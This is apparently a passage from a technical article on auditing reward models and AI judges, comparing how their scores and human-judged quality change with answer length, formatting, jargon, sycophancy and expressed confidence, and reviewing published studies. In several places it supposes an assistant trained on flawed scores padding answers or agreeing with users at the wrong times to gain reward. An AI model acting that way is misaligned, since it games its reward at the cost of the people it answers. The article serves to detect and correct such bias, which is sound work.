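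A useful check is to fit the model in the other direction, predicting the judge's score from human ratings and length. Noise would then push the length coefficient up instead of down, provided longer answers tend to be better. If the coefficient were still negative, this kind of noise could not explain it, and the case that AI judges favour brevity would be much stronger. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a near-zero coefficient in this direction, which is compatible with a mild preference for brevity, but they used different responses and mostly different judges.

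Maia Polo and colleagues also divided the Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. After they corrected for testing many features, none of the differences between people and judges was significant for technical questions, and they suggest that the differences arise mainly in subjective content. But the length coefficients were about as large for technical questions as for non-technical ones. For GPT-4.1 they were −0.60 for technical and −0.55 for non-technical questions, though only the non-technical coefficient was significant. As with overlapping intervals, the right comparison tests the difference between the two estimates, which is only 0.05 here. The researchers acknowledge that splitting the data reduced statistical power.

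### When equal slopes hide a fault

Separate slopes can also mislead, even without noise. Suppose that

reward = 0.6q + 0.2L and human quality = q,

where q and L again have a correlation of 0.5. The quality slope is 0.5. The reward slope is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2, which is also 0.5, so the excess slope is zero. But the reward model gives too little credit for quality and makes up the difference by rewarding length itself. An assistant trained on its scores could gain 0.2 for every standard deviation of padding.

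Putting the scores on a common scale may reveal the fault. If the reward model gives only 60% of the proper credit for every kind of quality, a reference improvement, such as correcting an error, will also get only 60%. The designer would then divide the reward slope by 0.6, which gives 0.83 and an excess of 0.33. But if q represents only how informative the answer is, and the reward model scores corrections properly, the reference improvement would indicate that the scores are already on the same scale, and the excess would stay at zero.

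A padding series exposes the fault because it changes length without adding information. A content series from the same starting answers shows the other half of the problem. Suppose quality rises by 1 point per standard deviation of length in the content series:

| Responses | Quality slope | Reward slope | Excess slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's ordinary answers | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0 |
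| Padding series | 0 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Content series | 1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.8 | −0.2 |

The reward model overvalues padding and undervalues information, and in ordinary answers the two errors cancel out. They would stop cancelling if training led the assistant to write more padding. If padding also annoys readers, so that quality falls by 0.1, the reward slope in the padding series is 0.14, which exceeds the quality slope by 0.24.

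*Judging the Judges* (2026) ran a similar pair of tests on five AI judges. In 50 pairs of responses, the longer one was mostly filler. In other pairs, the longer response was complete and the shorter one was cut off. Only the filler pairs can distinguish a judge that scores only length from one that scores only quality, because both would choose the complete response. Claude chose the complete response 96% of the time and slightly preferred the original to the version with filler, which suggests it was judging quality.

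If the designer could measure quality perfectly, controlling for it would also reveal the hidden credit for length, with coefficients of exactly 0.6 for quality and 0.2 for length. The length coefficient would be 0.37 with one noisy rating per answer and 0.26 with five. The padding series gives the right figure without perfect ratings, because the writer has kept the information constant and the raters' random errors average out over many prompts.

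## Finding the point where quality stops rising

The excess slopes so far are averages over a range of lengths. But the first hundred words of an answer usually help more than the tenth hundred, so the quality slope shrinks as answers get longer. If the reward slope does not shrink with it, the reward model can underreward length in short answers and overreward it in long ones, and the two errors can cancel out in the average.

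Pharmacologists also need to find the point where more stops helping. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), companies often first sold drugs at doses well above the point where a higher dose stops adding benefit. Some patients who took such doses of thiazide diuretics for high blood pressure developed low blood potassium. The guideline recommends trials that compare several doses. An audit can treat a feature such as length in the same way as a dose. The designer collects reward model scores and human ratings at several lengths, puts them on a common scale, fits a curve to each, and compares the two slopes at every length.

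### A curved quality line and a straight reward line

A common choice of curve is the Emax model,

effect = Emax × dose / (ED50 + dose),

where Emax is the largest possible effect and ED50 is the dose that produces half of it. *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model* (2025) traces the formula to Archibald Hill's work on how oxygen binds to haemoglobin.

Suppose the ratings of a content series fit quality = 2L/(150 + L), where L is the number of words. Quality can then rise by at most 2 points, and reaches half of that at 150 words. Its slope is 300/(150 + L)² points per word. The reward score rises steadily by 0.10 per 100 words.

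| Words | Quality | Quality slope per 100 words | Reward slope per 100 words | Excess slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.10 | −0.38 |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| 400 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 800 | 1.68 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1,200 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

By 1,200 words, quality has risen 1.78 points, an average of 0.15 per 100 words. The reward slope of 0.10 is lower than that average, but it exceeds the quality slope beyond about 400 words. An assistant that lengthens its answers from 400 words to 1,200 gains 0.80 in reward but only 0.32 in quality. A designer who looked only at the averages might increase the reward for length, which would widen this gap.

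An Emax curve never becomes completely flat, so the designer has to decide how small a gain is too small to matter. If a total gain of 0.2 points is too small, the plateau in this example runs from about 560 words to 1,200, the longest version tested. Defining the plateau by the curve's theoretical maximum instead is risky, because this curve reaches 95% of its maximum only at 2,850 words, where the designer has no data. A drug trial, *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* (2026), shows how uncertain such extrapolation can be. The highest dose tested was 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, and the estimated dose for 95% of the maximum effect was 0.242, with a confidence interval from 0.114 to 1.948.

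The tested lengths should also include at least one short enough to make the answer clearly worse. The FDA guideline warns that if all the doses in a trial are too high or too close together, they appear equivalent, and even the lowest may be more than patients need. Similarly, an audit of answers at 600, 800 and 1,000 words could find no difference in quality and miss that the plateau began at 300.

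### Why a non-significant gain is not a plateau

The point where quality seems to stop rising depends on the size of the study if the designer uses the simplest method, which is to compare each version with the next longer one and stop when the gain is no longer statistically significant. In the Emax example, quality rises by 0.23 between 400 and 800 words. If the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1.2, a study of 100 questions would typically give 0.23 ± 0.24, which is not significant, and the designer would conclude that quality stops rising at 400 words. With 400 questions, the typical result would be 0.23 ± 0.12, and the plateau would seem to start later.

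Food-safety regulators face this problem because they often use the highest dose at which a study found no significant harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* notes that studies with low statistical power tend to produce a higher value for this dose. An earlier document, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, reports how much harm such studies could have missed. For a limited number of substances, the upper bound on the extra risk at this dose ranged from about 3% to 30%.

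An equivalence test asks a better question, which is whether the data rule out a gain large enough to matter. In the version that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes, the researcher sets an upper and a lower bound in advance and tests whether the effect lies between them. A plateau needs only the upper bound, or margin, because a fall in quality is not a gain either. The designer adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated gain, which gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval, and checks whether the limit is below the margin. With a margin of 0.2:

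| Estimated gain | Standard error | Upper limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 | Undecided: the gain is not significant, but it could still matter |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | Plateau |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.17 | Plateau: the gain is real but too small to matter |
| 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.45 | Quality is still rising |

The margin should reflect what readers notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where researchers use a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because that is the difference at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". A designer could ask raters to compare pairs of answers in the same terms, and set the margin at the average difference in rating at which they first say "slightly better". The margin should apply to the total rise across the plateau, not to each step. In the Emax example, each 100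 words beyond the first 400 adds less than 0.09, but the next 400 words together add 0.23.

A designer can also use a margin to show that a reward model treats length properly. *Equivalence of dose response curves* (2015) tests whether the largest vertical gap between two curves is below a margin. If the designer lines up the reward and quality curves at the shortest version, a small excess slope that continues over a long range will eventually produce a gap larger than the margin.

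### Bends and declines

Segmented regression fits two straight lines that meet at a bend and estimates the bend's position. *Dynamical modeling of drug effect using hybrid systems* approximates an Emax curve with straight segments like these. The method works well if quality rises steadily and then levels off abruptly. If the curve flattens gradually, the estimated bend depends on which lengths the designer tested. Fitting the example's quality values at 100, 200, 400 and 800 words puts the bend at about 270 words. Fitting values from the same curve at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words puts it at about 510.

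Monotone regression assumes only that the curve never falls. If average ratings at four lengths are 4.0, 4.9, 5.3 and 5.1, it replaces the last two with their average, 5.2. This is reasonable if the drop is noise, but if the longest version really is worse, the fitted curve shows a plateau where quality declines.

Many researchers look for a decline by fitting a quadratic curve, but this can show a decline that isn't in the data. A quadratic can't stay flat, so it has to turn down after it flattens. When fitted to the five quality values in the table above, it peaks at about 990 words and then falls, even though each value is higher than the last.

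*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) found this error in a study of AI use and creativity. Workers rated their AI use on a 7-point scale, and their supervisors rated the workers' creativity. A quadratic curve suggested that creativity peaked at moderate use and then declined. But 38% of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% rated it between 6 and 7. The curve turned down at the top mainly because it had to fit the steep rise at the bottom. When Simonsohn left out the lowest group, the decline disappeared.

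His alternative is the two-lines test, explained in an earlier post, *Two-lines* (2017). It fits one line to the low values and another to the high values, and finds a peak only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope in its own range. The software chooses the dividing point by fitting a smooth curve and finding its highest point, then moving the division to give more data to whichever line has the weaker evidence. In the creativity study, the test found no significant evidence of a peak (p = 0.81).

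The two-lines test can't establish a plateau, because a second slope that is not significantly negative could be flat, rising or too uncertain to tell. A designer still needs the equivalence margin to establish one. The test also works poorly with only four lengths, because each line would be fitted to just two of them.

Some declines in quality with length are real. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether AI answers were correct, and they had an estimated 54% chance of rejecting a wrong answer if it was of medium length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Other declines come from how assistants choose length. The FDA guideline describes trials in which doctors raise the dose until a patient responds. The least responsive patients end up on the highest doses, so those doses look less effective than they are. If an assistant writes its longest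 answers to the hardest questions, the ratings of its natural answers could fall with length for the same reason, though the ratings of a graded series would not.

### Rating scales that run out of room

A plateau can also come from the rating scale. Suppose four versions of an answer deserve 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, but the scale stops at 7. Raters' opinions of each version vary with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone who thinks an answer deserves more than 7 gives it a 7. The average ratings are then about 5.0, 5.9, 6.6 and 6.9. Each version is a point better than the one before, but the final gain appears to be only 0.3. Since reward scores have no upper limit, a reward model that correctly added a point at each step would appear to overvalue the final step by 0.7 points. A 5-point scale makes the problem worse if good answers already get 4 or 5.

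In *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of language models for online counselling, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both received "Good" for 73% of their outputs, so the assessors had to rank the outputs to separate them. Ratings can also be too coarse to register a small change anywhere on the scale. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), an AI judge of speech gave recordings almost the same score after the researchers added a second of silence to each end. But when it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the one with added silence only 6.9% of the time, though other judges reacted differently.

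Chained comparisons avoid the top of the scale. Raters compare each version only with the next, and the designer adds up the log-odds:

| Comparison | Share choosing the longer version | Log-odds | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 and 400 words | 62% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 400 and 800 words | 52% | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The total has no maximum, so the curve would keep rising if people still clearly preferred the 800-word version. Comparing every version with the shortest one would bring the ceiling back. If two versions beat the shortest one 98% and 99% of the time, their log-odds differ by 0.7, but that difference depends on one vote in a hundred.

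Errors accumulate along the chain. With 200 pairs per comparison, each step has a standard error of about 0.15 and the total has one of about 0.26. The sum of the steps may also not match a direct comparison. The chain above implies that people would choose the 800-word version over the 100-word one 83% of the time, and the designer should test this directly. A tiny improvement that nearly everyone notices also adds a lot to the total, which can hide a plateau. Ratings from the middle of the scale can help to check for this.

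Balancing the order within each pair matters here too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) tested AI judges and found that an unbalanced order produced a bias 1.23 times as large as the typical difference the comparisons were meant to detect.

### How reward varies with length

Reward curves are easier to estimate than quality curves because reward scores are easier to collect than human judgments. The correction method that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 estimates the reward curve by local regression. To estimate the average score at 300 words, for example, it takes a fixed fraction of the responses, those closest to 300 words, and fits a straight line to them, giving the closest ones the most weight. The height of the line at 300 words is the estimate. After doing this at every length, the method repeats the fit several times with less weight on outliers.

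Subtracting the curve from the scores reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. This result does not show whether the corrected scores remain reliable when a developer uses them to select responses. A designer who has human ratings can draw a second curve through them and subtract only the difference between the two curves, which avoids assuming that quality is unrelated to length. The curves are useful for seeing where the slopes diverge but less useful for testing the divergence because, as Simonsohn points out, one amount of smoothing may produce a peak that another does not.

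Zhao and colleagues estimated the curve in 2025 with a small neural network whose only input is a response's length. They trained it to make its output correlate as strongly as possible with the reward score. They also trained the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's output, switching between the two kinds of training every eight steps. Because correlation doesn't depend on units, the network's output gives the shape of the curve but not the number of reward points per 100 words.

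Lamparth and colleagues found that the reward model's curve began to level off at about 100 tokens. They consider this consistent with each extra token adding less information as responses grow. That is plausible, but without a curve for human-judged quality, nobody can tell whether the reward model's curve flattened too early or too late. The training data also came from a single collection of conversations, so the 100-token figure may not apply to models trained on longer answers.

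Removing the curve made the reward model's accuracy depend less on whether people had preferred the shorter or the longer response in a pair. For the version based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when they had preferred the shorter one, and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues still question whether the correlation between length and reward should be zero, because people often favour detailed responses and users sometimes ask for them.

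*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well language models support people in a crisis, gives a reason for that doubt. Removing the overall effect of length from its scores moved one model six places in the ranking. The researchers think this probably over-corrects, because the content clinicians want, such as a crisis line or a safety plan, makes a reply longer.

Some studies use the logarithm of length instead of fitting a flexible curve. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, for one set of medical questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59 rise in AI judges' scores. This implies a rise of 0.59 per 100 words between 100 and 200 words, but only about 0.15 per 100 words between 400 and 800. The flattening comes from the formula, so it isn't evidence that the judges' scores flattened. A logarithm also never stops rising, so this formula can't reveal a plateau.

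### Why quality flattens

If an assistant puts the most important information first, each further sentence tends to matter less. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gives some evidence of this in a study of what assistants leave out. It used 100 everyday questions, such as where to put a generator during a storm. Each had two or three critical items, which could change the user's decision or protect them, and two or three optional ones, which were useful but safe to omit. Five assistants answered the questions with and without a stored note saying that the user preferred short, simple answers, felt overwhelmed by details, or both.

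| Assistant | Median words, without and with a note | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 and 84 | 88% and 70% | 45% and 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 and 152 | 96% and 89% | 61% and 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 and 144 | 94% and 87% | 57% and 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 and 108 | 97% and 94% | 47% and 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 279 and 146 | 98% and 94% | 58% and 41% |

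All five lost more optional items than critical ones, although Cahyono had predicted that they would cut both alike. The table also shows that the roughly 130 extra words in Haiku's longer answers raised its share of optional items by 17 percentage points and its share of critical items by 4.

The 4 points gained on critical items may still matter more than the 17 gained on optional ones. If a question has as many critical items as optional ones, the critical items account for most of the gain in quality once each is worth more than about four optional ones. When a planted note made Gemini answer the generator question in five words, "Under an eave or awning", the answer left out the warning about carbon monoxide. A small average gain can therefore consist of no gain on most questions and a vital one on a few. Before concluding that quality has stopped rising, a designer should check whether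 the longer versions contain critical items that the shorter ones lack.

The study measured the content of answers, not human opinions of their quality. Language models wrote the questions and items, and AI judges decided which items each answer contained. When another model played the user, it made harmful or uninformed plans about as often after short answers as after long ones (20% to 23% in every condition). But that model could fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, which human readers might not be able to do.

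### Questions with different plateaus

The best length depends on the question, so a curve that pools many questions may describe none of them. Suppose an audit has three equally common types of question. Quality rises by 0.3 per 100 words for all three, but stops rising at 100 words for the first type, 400 for the second and 800 for the third. The slope of the pooled curve is then 0.3 per 100 words up to 100 words, 0.2 from 100 to 400, 0.1 from 400 to 800, and zero after that. The pooled curve flattens gradually, even though quality stops rising abruptly for every question.

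Suppose a reward model gives every answer exactly this pooled credit for length. Its excess slope is zero at every length, but its credit is wrong for all three types. For the simplest type, lengthening an answer from 100 words to 800 adds 1.0 to reward and nothing to quality. For the most demanding type, the first 800 words add 2.4 to quality but only 1.3 to reward.

Psychologists have found the same kind of blurring in learning. The average of many people's progress follows a smooth curve of diminishing gains, but Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found that a model made of separate pieces fitted 25,280 individual curves significantly better than one smooth curve did. According to the FDA guideline, a patient's own dose-response curve also usually differs from the group average.

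A designer should sort the questions into types before looking at the results, for example by whether they ask for a fact, an explanation or a plan, and fit the curves separately for each type. Estimating a plateau for each question is possible in principle, but four versions and a few ratings give only a rough idea of where it starts.

The plateau can also differ between aspects of quality. In *DistressBench*, longer replies scored higher mainly for compassionate engagement, and length made no difference to scores for restraint. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (Janakiraman and Ghoraani, 2025) tested summaries of 50, 100 and 150 tokens by 17 language models. The shortest were the most consistent with the source, but AI judges rated the longest highest for quality. A designer who collects separate ratings for accuracy and completeness may find that accuracy starts to fall while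 completeness is still rising. There is then no single plateau until the designer decides how much accuracy to give up for more completeness.

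## What published comparisons found for length, style and confidence

Published studies rarely increase a feature in steps and measure both reward and human-judged quality at each step. Most compare two versions of a response and count how often a reward model scores each one higher and how often people prefer it, although Polyrating and Bridge fit slopes to natural responses. The counts suggest that reward models score length, jargon and vagueness more favorably than people do. For confidence, there is good evidence about how reward models score answers but very little about how people rate the same answers.

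### Edits that shortened or lengthened summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early comparison from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then had labellers improve existing summaries with small edits. Other labellers, who did not know which version was edited, chose between each edited summary and the original. The reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, scored the same pairs.

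| Effect of the edit on length | People preferred the edit | 6.7B model preferred it | 1.3B model preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% | 86.8% |

Extra credit for length would explain both of the 6.7B model's results. It counts against edits that remove words and makes up for other errors when edits add them. Random errors alone would not explain both results, because errors frequent enough to cut 76.2% to 66.0% for shortening edits would also have cut 88.6% to about 74% for lengthening edits, and the model preferred the lengthening edits 89.2% of the time.

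People also preferred the lengthening edits more often than the shortening ones, by 12.4 percentage points, perhaps because adding a missing fact helps more than cutting a redundant one. The 6.7B model's gap was 23.2 points, which exceeds the human gap by 10.8 points. Expecting the model to treat both kinds of edit alike would mean counting all 23.2 points as its error.

This excess can't be expressed per word, because the results do not include how many words the edits added or removed. The two kinds of edit may also have fixed different faults. If shortening edits mostly removed false statements, and the model was poor at detecting those, it would score such edits too low even if it did not reward length. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for shortening edits (62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people), but the model's figure is still lower.

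Stiennon and colleagues ran two padding tests, with mixed results. When they used a post's title as its summary, the 6.7B model scored the title written once above the title written twice in 58.4% of pairs, and the smaller model did so in 84.6%. When they added "What should I do?" to summaries of stories that did not ask for advice, the 6.7B model scored the original higher in 74.5% of pairs and the smaller model in 34.3%. The larger model usually scored padded summaries lower, so the higher scores it gave longer summaries probably weren't due to word count alone.

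The researchers also estimated quality slopes, using summaries of news articles that people had rated from 1 to 7. For each of ten sources of summaries, they estimated how much the rating rose per 100 extra characters. Five of the ten were:

| Source of the summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating | Rating gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained with human feedback | 166 | 4.86 | 1.28 |
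| 6.7B model trained with human feedback | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| 6.7B model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| Reference summaries from news sites | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |

The largest slope is nine times the smallest, so quality rises with length at different rates even within one task. Shorter summaries did not always have steeper slopes. For example, summaries from a 6.7B model with no training in summarisation averaged 142 characters, and their quality rose by only 0.30 per 100 characters.

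The steepest slopes are also extrapolations, because the lengths of the 1.3B feedback-trained model's summaries had a standard deviation of just 30 characters and few differed by 100. The paper gives no reward slope for the same news summaries, so these figures show only how human-judged quality changes with length.

### Five features judged by people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and models judge the same pairs of responses. They tested five features: length, structure (formatting as a list), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. In each pair, only one response exaggerated the feature being tested.

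Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used questions about language-processing research, which call for specific answers.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid online raters judged four of the features. Three of the authors judged vagueness because the questions often required specialist knowledge, but these raters knew what the study was about. The models were four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data, and three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

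The study uses two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version. Human skew is the same share for the human majority.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different versions.

Average miscalibration was 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

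The results for jargon and structure show why a reward model's preferences need to be compared with people's. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 20.9%. The models also strongly preferred lists, but people liked lists about as much. A designer who treated 50% as the correct rate would have wrongly concluded that the models were biased toward lists and almost neutral on jargon.

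For length, the reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward slope is therefore probably positive and the quality slope probably negative. If so, the excess slope is positive whatever units reward and quality are measured in.

The raters often disagreed with one another about length. Their average agreement was 71.9% on the 89 pairs that remained after leaving out ties and three-way splits. This measure counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so raters choosing at random would score 75% if they never chose a tie, and about 71% if they chose ties as often as each response. The majority vote on a single pair is therefore unreliable, and some of the models' disagreement with it is probably noise. The overall preference for shorter versions is more reliable, because a split as uneven as 33.7% over 89 pairs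 would occur less than 1% of the time if people had no preference. Raters agreed more about structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with which one was preferred. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. On average, the reward model tended to score the response with more of a feature higher, while people tended slightly to prefer the one with less. Because these are correlations, the difference between them is not an excess slope.

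The training data may explain part of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that features stood out more in their controlled pairs, while responses in the training data often differed in other ways too. If the responses with jargon also tended to be more expert, for example, a reward model could have learned to reward the jargon itself.

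Each pair has only two levels of the feature, so the results give a difference instead of a curve. Suppose readers like an answer with two technical terms but dislike one with ten. Comparing none with ten would show only that they dislike jargon, and a designer who penalised every technical term as a result would make some answers worse. Skew also does not measure how far apart the two scores are.

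### When the averages match

For sycophancy, people preferred the more agreeable version in about half of the pairs. The reward models preferred it slightly less often, and the general-purpose judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Although the reward models' average was close to the human one, they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

Suppose that people prefer the agreeable version in 50 of 100 pairs, and a reward model also prefers it in 50, but only 30 of those are the same pairs. The model and people then disagree on 40 pairs, 20 where only the model prefers the agreeable version and 20 where only people do. A model that chose at random would disagree with people on about 50.

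An average excess slope of zero can hide the same problem. A reward model might give too much credit for agreeing with users who are wrong and too little for agreeing with users who are right. An assistant trained on its scores would agree at the wrong times, even if it agreed no more often overall. The designer should therefore check whether the excess slope varies between prompts by more than noise would produce, especially since the raters' agreement on sycophancy was only 74.1%.

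The OpenAI edits show a similar pattern. The 6.7B model and people preferred the lengthening edits at almost the same rate, but they chose the same version in only 80.2% of the comparisons where the labeller was sure. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree 80.3% of the time, so the matching rates are no evidence that the model could distinguish the additions people would reject.

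### What retraining changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the reward models' preference for each feature. They took training pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the response people had rejected, and trained the models to prefer the other response. The average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

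The results differed between features. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
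| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only vagueness and jargon show a clear fall in miscalibration. The models' preference for length moved much closer to the human rate, but their choices matched people's on only slightly more pairs. The models may have learned to reward length less in general without learning when extra length helps. Noise in the human votes could also have hidden some improvement. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the calculation ignores that the results before and after retraining come from the same pairs.

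The retraining may have made the reward models worse at judging structure. They already preferred lists about as often as people did, so training them to prefer lists less moved their preferences away from people's. The method always adds the feature to the losing response, which amounts to assuming that more of it never improves an answer. People's preference for lists contradicts that assumption.

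Retraining on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the preference for longer versions from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate of 33.7%. The preference for jargon fell to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Retraining also lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

### Bold text, emojis and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested more kinds of formatting, but had no people judge the controlled pairs. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by removing the feature from responses that contained it, then had seven models compare the two versions. Six of the models preferred the version with bold text in 77.5% to 99.25% of pairs, counting ties as half, and the seventh preferred it in 37.5%. The rates varied more for emojis, from 15% to 97.25%.

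The human figures come from votes in Chatbot Arena. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the responses that people preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected. But the preferred responses were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and probably differed in content, so the votes don't measure how much people value bold text itself.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate, which assumes that removing the formatting leaves quality unchanged. But bold text may help a reader find the main point of a long answer, so some preference for it could be reasonable. The study shows that scores usually rise with bold text, but not whether they rise more than quality does.

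It also shows how little data can create such a sensitivity. A reward model trained on data with every response containing bold text removed preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 88%.

### Expressed confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a statement of either high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3) to the same response. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, both for responses that RewardBench lists as the better of a pair and for those it lists as the worse. If the worse response is wrong, stating more confidence in it should reduce its quality, so the reward slope has the wrong sign.

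Leng and colleagues had no human ratings, and assistants rarely end an answer with a confidence score unless someone asks for one. But they showed that training can change how a reward model scores stated confidence. They fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. It then gave the worse responses a higher score with low confidence than with high confidence.

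*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) tested ordinary phrases on both people and a reward model. Twenty-five participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The reward model scored openings of this kind as responses to questions about capital cities.

| Type of opening | Example | People relied on it | Average reward score |
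|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The answer is" | 86.3% | 4.03 |
| Confident | "I'm very certain it's" | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 9.5% | −1.86 |

People treated plain and confident openings almost alike, but the reward model scored the plain ones 3.2 points higher, a larger gap than the 2.7 points between confident and hedged openings. Its scores therefore didn't simply rise with confidence. The model may also score such fragments differently from complete answers.

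The human figures measure reliance, not quality. The participants never saw an answer, so they could not judge whether the confidence was justified. A false answer is more harmful when a confident opening persuades someone to rely on it.

Fein and colleagues varied both confidence and correctness, using questions with known answers. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models scored an incorrect answer significantly higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. As in the 2024 test, reward rose with confidence where quality should fall.

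When the correct answer contained a hedge and the incorrect one did not, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. In the pairs where the models switched to the incorrect answer, the hedge lowered the score by more than correctness raised it. The reference improvement here is replacing a wrong answer with the right one. Few readers would consider a hedge as bad as a wrong answer, so the penalty for hedging was probably too large.

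In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked which label each reward model scored highest. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness, which should be high, ranged from 0.001 to 0.350 across the five models.

The researchers could run these tests without human raters because the correct answers were known, but known answers show only whether quality should rise or fall. Measuring how much a hedge lowers the quality of a correct answer would still require human ratings.

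*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* compares how people and AI judges decide whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no marker of confidence, but 73.7% when they contained a hedge. The share fell from 95.0% to 47.8% for a small Llama 3 model and rose slightly for GPT-4 Turbo.

The wording made almost no difference to people's accuracy. Three people judged 100 answers with each type of wording, and they were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. This shows that some AI judges make an error that people avoid. It doesn't show how fast human-judged quality rises with confidence, because the task was to judge correctness, which a hedge does not change. A user without a reference answer might reasonably prefer a correct answer that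 doesn't express unnecessary doubt.

The penalty for hedging can also reverse a ranking. When a larger Llama 3 model compared the outputs of a stronger and a weaker model, the stronger model won 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty also removes hedges. They expect scores to rise with stated confidence among responses of the same length, but they did not test this directly.

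These studies show that reward models and AI judges often penalise hedges, sometimes when a hedge is appropriate. None of the studies had people rate the quality of true and false claims at several levels of confidence, so they don't provide the human slope needed to calculate an excess slope.

### Results by study design

| Feature | Design | Human result | Model result | What the design can show |
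|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stiennon and colleagues: improving edits that shortened or lengthened summaries | Preferred 76.2% of shorter edits and 88.6% of longer ones | 6.7B model: 66.0% and 89.2% | Likely excess credit for length, but no amount per word |
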